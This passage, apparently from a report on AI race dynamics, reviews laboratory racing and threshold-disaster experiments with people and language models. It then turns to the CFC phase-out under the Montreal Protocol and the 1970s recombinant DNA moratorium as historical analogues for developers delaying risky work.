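| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by rushing, whatever the rival does, and two rushing players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which both players do best if both are careful, but a player whose rival rushes does better by rushing too. Players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, however, which makes a small lead very tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize by half a step. With a 60% maximum, that move carries a risk of only 6.7% and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103.

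People chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The 10% treatment, which they added later, is weak evidence that people responded to risk, because 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Its higher rate of Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

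Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in the 2,888 decisions that players made after the first round. Their fullest statistical model gives these estimates:

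| Difference between players | Odds of choosing Unsafe | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent just played Unsafe, not Safe | 1.8 times as high | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| One step further behind | 1.3 times as high | Barely (p = 0.048) |
| Played Unsafe in the first round | 1.2 times as high | No |
| Maximum risk of 90%, not 10% | 0.8 times as high | No |
| Picked a gamble one level bolder | 0.98 times as high | No |

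The estimate for the opponent's move applies to a player who has just played Safe, and the estimate for being behind applies when both players have just played Safe. The effect of position reverses among players who have just played Unsafe, with those further behind slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. Leaving the first-round choice out of the model also makes the effect of position insignificant. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title, and the finding that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent did is better supported.

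Even that finding is less certain than it appears in the table. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the figure for the opponent's last move falls from 1.8 to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The study did not randomize opponents' moves, so some of the association may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to rush from the start.

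The experiment also cannot show how much of the rushing came from competition, because every player had a rival. In Gan's model, most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for the prize, but none of the experiment's treatments tested anything comparable.

The £2 prize is another limitation. A company has far more at stake, and it decides through managers, engineers and investors who may disagree. The experiment is a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect, such as rushing when a rival rushes, but the 56% is not an estimate of how often a real developer would cut corners.

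The biggest difference between this game and AI development is that each player's risk was private. A player who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback, and neither could one who lost. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do better by coming second. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 units, while one who plays Unsafe from the start can expect 6.8. An AI company can't escape a catastrophe by losing the race. Players in this experiment had a protection that real developers lack, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, they had no reason to hold back for anyone else's sake, because their setbacks hurt only themselves.

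### Shared disasters and the danger threshold

Economists had already studied shared disasters in the laboratory, with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then made a single decision about how much to give.

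When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when the size of the loss was uncertain, somewhere between €10 and €20. But when the threshold itself could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, students pledged slightly more than when they knew it and gave about half as much, 77 chips per group instead of 151. Across the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, disaster was certain in 16 and at least 80% likely in the other four, and it occurred in all 20.

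The collapse occurs because each student gains by holding back chips, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a group plans to buy 200 chips, enough to be completely safe. A student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid back €0.05. The missing chip adds a 1-in-100 chance of losing €15, an average loss of only €0.15. If students know the threshold is exactly 150, however, the last chip needed to reach it is worth the full €15, so those who expect the others to pay will pay as well.

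The switch between the two games should come where the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide, since €15 divided by €0.95 is 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with ranges on either side of that line:

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
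|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the top and bottom rows are identical to those from 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows, which fit the prediction well. With a range of 145 to 155, six groups fell short of complete safety, but each still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was ten chips wider, no group had any chance of avoiding it.

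AI developers are in a similar position if they agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but don't know how capable a system must be to cause one. In these experiments, groups that agreed on the size of the harm still failed to cooperate unless their members knew fairly precisely where the danger began. Promises were less reliable without that knowledge, so a developer's pledge to wait may also be less reliable when nobody can say what level of capability developers should stay below.

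Groups do better when their members can watch each other over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, 30% of groups reached $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, and 70% of these reached $120. With only ten groups per treatment, the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, though contributions after the warning did rise significantly. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, made little difference.

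Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. Better science about where danger begins may therefore help but not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg favor adding penalties that do not depend on fear of the disaster, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a treaty.

However, none of these groups was racing. Nobody won a prize by giving less than the others, and a student who held back gained at most a few euros. Frontier developers face both a possible shared disaster and a contest for a large prize, and neither kind of experiment combined the two.

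### AI models in the same games

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven commercial language models into the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but several of the others were small and cheap. Each model played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56% over the same rounds. The models also differed in how they reacted to the maximum risk. The table compares five of them with people and with a simulation, built by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread by imitation:

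| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but people hardly did. Opus 5, which is not in the table, reacted even more strongly than the Gemini models, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

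People varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while every Opus 5 game fit one of two. GPT-5.4 nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was little help in predicting GPT-5.4 nano's.

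The models were also easy to steer through the prompt. A sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had no measurable effect on how they played. A developer that let an AI model decide when to rush might therefore get whatever policy its instructions implied.

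Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two nano models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. This is weak evidence about the effect of extra rivals, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, the payoffs changed with the number of players, and no people played these versions for comparison.

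It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when working out the new state of the race after a move and 17% when calculating expected earnings.

A model can also identify the more profitable strategy without following it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six AI players try to collect 120 units over ten rounds. Each player started with 40. If a group fell short, its members lost all the units they had kept with a probability the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. Below 50%, players as a group do best by giving nothing. Four of the five models gave about an equal share at every risk above zero, and four of the five gave even when there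 was no risk. Three of them could usually identify the more profitable strategy when asked separately, but this hardly changed what they gave. In the original human version of the game, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Groups of identical models that cooperated reliably could fail when one player was replaced. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, with each player giving almost exactly its share. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more than they needed to and could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B in the group. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with students showed a similar problem: in both of the groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one person gave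 far less than promised. An agreement to wait is similarly fragile if it works only when every developer does exactly its part.

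## CFCs: chemical makers and the search for a substitute, 1974 to the present

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were first adopted as a safer option. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In the 1920s General Motors' laboratories found a replacement that did not burn, was barely toxic and cost little to make, and DuPont sold it as Freon. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts.

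In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, described a hazard of CFCs that ordinary safety tests could not have caught. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and some crops would grow poorly. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC emissions of a million tons a year would eventually remove 7 to 13% of the ozone, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the science and policy. The world then produced about half that much a year, and about 70% of it went into spray cans.

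No company had more to lose than DuPont. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy, reports that DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its CFC sales were about $600 million in 1988.

### The promise and the first search for substitutes

On June 30, 1975, DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone (quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*). The promise depended on evidence and did not mention rivals, so as written, DuPont was offering to delay unilaterally. But it did not say how much ozone loss would count or who would judge the evidence, so it could keep selling CFCs for years without clearly breaking its word. It also asked Congress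 and regulators to wait two or three years while scientists did more research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

DuPont's customers moved faster than DuPont did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then phased out nonessential aerosol uses. European governments mostly declined to go as far, and the British firm ICI and the French firm Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American makers lost about 20% of the global market. These makers also had more factory capacity than they could use, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. The US government had imposed a delay on American makers only, and this affected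 how DuPont approached regulation from then on.

DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, or roughly $14 million a year, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1980 it published its findings that several compounds were safe enough for the environment and had the right physical properties for some uses, though not all. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, describe the candidates as either too toxic or too expensive.

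DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this to National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983, which cut the forecast loss of ozone to between 2 and 4%, and to the Reagan administration's low interest in new regulation. The campaign paper dates the halt to Reagan's arrival in office in 1981, which would place it after the political change but before the reassuring reports. DuPont itself blamed the market. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

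### Why no maker would switch alone

Heckert's explanation was largely true, though it was also convenient for DuPont. DuPont and its rivals expected the substitutes for the two most common CFCs to sell for five to ten times as much. The refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If it accounts for 0.5%, for example, a substitute at ten times the price adds 4.5% to the cost of the appliance. Consumers could have absorbed that increase if every manufacturer had switched, but a manufacturer that switched alone would have been at a serious disadvantage. Manufacturers in a competitive market would therefore keep buying CFCs from whoever still sold them.

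Making a substitute required hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, and some substitutes also required customers to use new equipment. CFC-22, a partial substitute, was already in large-scale production and did much less damage to ozone. It could have replaced CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners, but manufacturers would have had to redesign the machines, and they had no reason to.

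DuPont also would not have protected the ozone layer much by quitting. CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them, and the aerosol ban had already shown that production would shift abroad. A maker that stopped alone would have borne the full cost of the delay, and most of the danger would have remained.

### DuPont asks for a global limit

Two developments ended the calm of the early 1980s. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986, and the administration knew that a limit only in the United States would put American companies at a disadvantage. Then in 1985 British scientists reported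 that early-spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reexamined the evidence using production figures that the makers collected through their trade association. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the aerosol business. They calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict domestic regulation was coming unless the industry acted first.

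That September DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, and noted that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. It argued for a limit on the grounds that nobody could say how much growth would be safe, and said that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that neither the market nor regulators had given anyone a reason to commercialize the substitutes, and that with the right incentives makers could introduce them in volume in about five years.

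The European makers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them. They could not tell from the request alone whether DuPont was sincere. They eventually accepted a cap, but only one that left room for some growth.

### What the Montreal Protocol changed

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, according to a White House summary. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. The treaty adopted neither the 20-to-30-year transition that DuPont had wanted nor the complete phase-out within ten years that the EPA had wanted.

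The shared timetable removed the main reason not to switch. A refrigerator maker could no longer count on a cheap supply from another seller, and a chemical company could expect customers for its expensive substitute. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty led companies to expect research into solutions to be profitable, and that they then found those solutions sooner and more cheaply than anyone had forecast (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington.

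The treaty's timetable bound only the countries that signed it, so a country outside the treaty could have built a business selling CFCs to everyone else. The negotiators addressed this by restricting trade with nonmembers. *Article 4*, the text of the trade rules kept by the United Nations Environment Programme, required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from nonmembers within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to nonmembers either. A further provision extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, so nonmembers could also lose foreign markets for goods such as refrigerators.

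Under these trade rules, a nonmember loses only a few small markets if the members are few and small, but most of its customers if nearly all the large economies have joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from a simple model that linking trade to a shared good can at best create a coordination game, which is the stag hunt again. The trade rules do not by themselves make countries expect others to join. Countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", as the economist Scott Barrett put it in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

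The Montreal Protocol had that assurance early. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. It helped a great deal that fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the business, because their home governments could negotiate in one room. Governments were sometimes too close to the companies. Benedick's team found an official European negotiating instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead.

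Poorer countries objected for a different reason, which was that industrialized countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Yet consumption in developing countries was rising fast enough to cancel out the treaty's cuts if they stayed out. In London in June 1990, industrialized countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Developing countries had also asked for access to the substitute technology, but governments rejected compulsory licensing, which left DuPont and its largest rivals in control of the new chemicals. By 2009, every country had ratified the treaty.

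### The phase-out announcement of March 1988

Early in 1988, between the signing and the London meeting, three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its 1975 promise. Heckert replied on March 4 that the company stood by the commitment but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On March 15 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The company's own analysis now showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even under an accelerated version of the treaty, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

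DuPont's announcement had no end date. Officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, the time needed to test them for toxicity and build the plants. A month later, 15 makers of foam food packaging promised to stop using the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* contrasted their deadline with DuPont's lack of one. Glas, the head of DuPont's Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company aimed to finish by the turn of the century.

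DuPont kept selling CFCs while it developed safer replacements, rather than stopping sales until they were ready. The future sales it gave up were ones that the treaty was likely to take away anyway. An ICI manager called the announcement no great shift, because everyone could see that CFCs would eventually go. Still, DuPont had committed to more than the law required, and it lost some goodwill among customers who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs.

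DuPont consistently underestimated how fast it could phase out CFCs. In January 1990 it told Congress that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. Twenty-one months later, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont set 1996 as its own target for phasing them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). The German manufacturer Hoechst stopped producing CFCs in 1994.

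### Rivals share the cost of testing

Any substitute had to match the low toxicity of CFCs, and a small change to a molecule can make it far more poisonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont had recently begun a two-year animal test of a promising new electronics solvent and learned before the test ended that the chemical was highly toxic. A company that discovered such toxicity late could lose its lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

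Within months of the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the world's main CFC producers agreed to test the leading candidate substitutes together, with one program for toxicity and another for environmental effects. Testing cost $3 million to $5 million per compound, according to *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* by Michael Derelanko, a toxicologist at DuPont's American competitor Allied-Signal. By the time he wrote, testing had cost about $25 million in total and the toxicity program had 15 member companies, so an equal split would have come to less than $2 million each.

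For the largest firms, sharing tests mattered more for the time it saved than for the money. DuPont alone committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, so the savings were minor. Few laboratories could run long inhalation studies, and separate programs would have competed for the same places. The test chemicals were also scarce because nobody made them commercially yet, and producing enough for a study sometimes cost more than the study itself. One set of results could satisfy regulators in many countries, who would otherwise have asked each company for its own.

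Rivals had good reason to be wary, because the impurities in a chemical can reveal how a company makes it. The group solved this by having each member send a list of likely impurities to an independent accounting firm, which merged the lists for each chemical and passed them on without company names. Toxicologists could then set purity limits that every producer could meet, without learning anyone's process.

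The companies shared only their toxicity testing, since none of them could profit from keeping the results secret. They all needed to know whether HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC-12, was safe to breathe, but each wanted to be first to make it cheaply. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI. The toxicity program grew to 17 producers and was practically finished by late 1995, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety of selected fluorocarbon alternatives*, a summary of its results.

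### Science or profit

DuPont always said the science had persuaded it. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. Benedick also calls science the indispensable element in the treaty's success, though he is speaking of governments as much as companies.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered more than DuPont admitted. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals, made in smaller amounts by the few firms with the necessary skills and sold at higher margins. Even the freeze could help in the short run, because limited supply supports prices. Joseph Glas said that with 70% of a $3 billion business about to disappear, "there is a tremendous market potential." Some outsiders, including the head of the UN Environment Programme, also cited the expiry of the CFC patents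 as a motive, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

The dates help to separate the explanations:

| Date | Evidence on ozone | Regulation in prospect | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Academy of Sciences forecast a 16% loss | US limits beyond aerosols | Against |
| 1982–83 | Forecast cut to 2–4% | Little | Against; research halted in this period |
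| September 1986 | Ozone hole found, cause disputed | US limits, or a treaty | For a worldwide cap |
| March 1988 | Losses measured over populated areas | Treaty signed, stricter US bills pending | For a complete phase-out |

In 1980, DuPont helped to organize a lobby against regulation, even though the scientific forecast was at its worst, its CFC margins were already poor, and it had just published a list of possible substitutes. Alarming science and the hope of profit were therefore not enough to win its support for limits. One important difference in 1986, when DuPont did support limits, was that governments had begun to negotiate a treaty that could bind European makers as well. DuPont made its support depend on assurances from American officials that the Europeans would gain no advantage from the terms.

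The science had changed too. Total production had been falling in 1980 but was growing again by 1986, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that the danger from CFCs came from growth in production. The speed of the 1988 decision is also hard to explain without the panel's report. But Falkner notes that the report did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have argued, as most CFC users did, that the treaty was a reasonable compromise. Instead, it chose to act before the rules tightened, as it expected they would, and one executive warned colleagues that a competitor would take the credit if they hesitated.

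The most plausible account combines the explanations. Scientific evidence made strict regulation likely, and the prospect of a treaty meant that regulation could avoid favoring foreign rivals. Substitutes then gave DuPont a way to profit under the new rules. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. This is hard to confirm, because no one can test what would have happened without one of these factors, and most of the testimony about motives comes from people who wanted credit for the outcome.

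The expected profits were also less secure than they looked. Electronics companies had said they could not do without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent and the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, but they did not wait for DuPont's replacement. AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, found a cleaner derived from citrus fruit, and other firms changed their processes so circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's alternative. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers made from scarce CFCs.

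### How much safer the substitutes were

The chemical makers offered two families of replacements. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. They still contain chlorine, but HCFC-123, for example, has less than 2% of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-12. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

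People knew about both problems at the time. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, formerly called CFC-22, might soon be unacceptable, and companies expanded production of it anyway. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, the company replied that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and leave customers using CFCs for longer. This argument was self-interested, but a firm will indeed spend less on an interim product if it expects regulators to ban it before the product pays for itself. In 1990, Congress set a ban on HCFC-22 that allowed some years of use first.

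Refrigerators could have avoided both families. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The large German manufacturers first campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had about 90% of the German household market. American safety rules on flammable gases kept them out of the United States. The chemical companies had little reason to develop this option because it needed none of their new products.

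HFCs later went through the same cycle as CFCs. In 2015 the EPA moved some of them from its list of safe substitutes to its list of prohibited ones, according to JD Supra. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs on a shared schedule. The US government then ordered an 85% cut with wide support from business, and a manufacturers' trade group was among those that had asked for it, according to Courthouse News.

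By then the companies had a newer family of chemicals to sell, the hydrofluoroolefins, which cause much less warming. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in them. Its chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to promote the new products and, according to The Intercept (2018), to hold off options that were better for the environment.

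Even so, the substitutes were much safer than what they replaced. The 2013 review estimates that unchecked emissions could have destroyed up to two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065, and projects that the layer will instead recover by around that year. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed global warming.

### How air monitoring exposed a breach

Countries in the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and a government may not know about an illegal factory, or may not report it. But CFCs have no significant natural source, last for decades, and spread around the world, so instruments on a remote island or mountain can measure total global emissions, which makes cheating harder to hide.

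All members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily faster as old foam and equipment leaked the last of their gas. Instead the decline slowed after about 2012, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that somebody must be making it again. Many clues pointed to China, and The Daily Climate's news digest *Ozone and alcohol* noted that the increase in emissions was large enough to delay the repair of the ozone layer.

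The global readings showed that someone was cheating, but not where. Stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of the Chinese mainland, recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. Scientists used computer models of the weather to trace much of the increase to the eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities increased inspections and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

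The method took about five years to produce a public alarm, could trace emissions to a region but not to a factory, and would have worked less well where no station was downwind. But the scientists did not need permission to enter a plant or see a company's accounts, because they could measure the CFC-11 that had drifted across the border.

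## Recombinant DNA: waiting for weakened bacteria, 1974 to 1982

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms so that bacteria will copy it. Biologists cut the DNA with a restriction enzyme, which recognizes a short sequence and often leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. They join the chosen gene to a *vector*, usually a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and put the vector into a bacterium. The gene is copied as the bacterium multiplies, which is called cloning. The bacterium may also make the protein that the gene encodes, so a tank of bacteria could in principle produce human insulin.

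Biologists worried about the bacterium they used most, *Escherichia coli*, because it commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A strain carrying a toxin gene or a gene from a tumor virus might colonize a laboratory worker and spread from there.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*. When she described this at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after consulting other scientists he suspended the work. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to splice DNA and used it to make the hybrid molecules, but she sterilized them instead of putting them into bacteria.

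Berg delayed unilaterally, and his group lost the chance to be the first to clone a gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the delay gave an opportunity to Stanley Cohen, a geneticist down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They avoided viruses, applied the new splicing method to bacterial plasmids, and showed in 1973 that *E. coli* would copy the spliced plasmids. Later that year another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished, and he was upset.

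### The letter of July 1974

Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which put Berg in charge of a committee. On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

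- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They asked only for caution with experiments that put animal DNA into plasmids, because animal cells might contain sequences resembling tumor viruses. Morrow's frog experiment was one of these, so even the work that had alarmed people most could continue.

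The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg's committee acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments.

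Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, as did other leaders in the field, so the people best placed to take advantage of a pause promised to observe it. Cook-Deegan's review for a US bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Industry stopped too. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly wrote in 1983 that his organization had halted work until after the meeting. But there were no inspections or penalties, and without inspections a quiet breach could have escaped the record, which is a form of the selection problem that affects all such cases.

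The signers kept competing in other ways. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer technique because the filing deadline was close. Berg learned of the application before the meeting and worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussion.

The voluntary deferral lasted seven months, though Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts a two-year moratorium ending with the NIH guidelines of June 1976. Molecular biologists had plenty of other work in the meantime. Groups at Harvard and Cambridge University developed ways to read DNA sequences, and the Harvard method cut the time needed by roughly a factor of ten. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Har Gobind Khorana's group built a working gene from chemicals. The delay therefore harmed biologists less than it would have harmed a company with a single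 product, and they came back to cloning with better tools.

### Asilomar and the weakened bacterium

A group of 155 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 51 came from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media.

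Nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The solution was containment, which let scientists study a possible hazard while limiting the harm if it proved real. The meeting adopted the principles that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). Participants debated a draft section by section, voted by show of hands, and overwhelmingly agreed that most of the research could go ahead on these terms.

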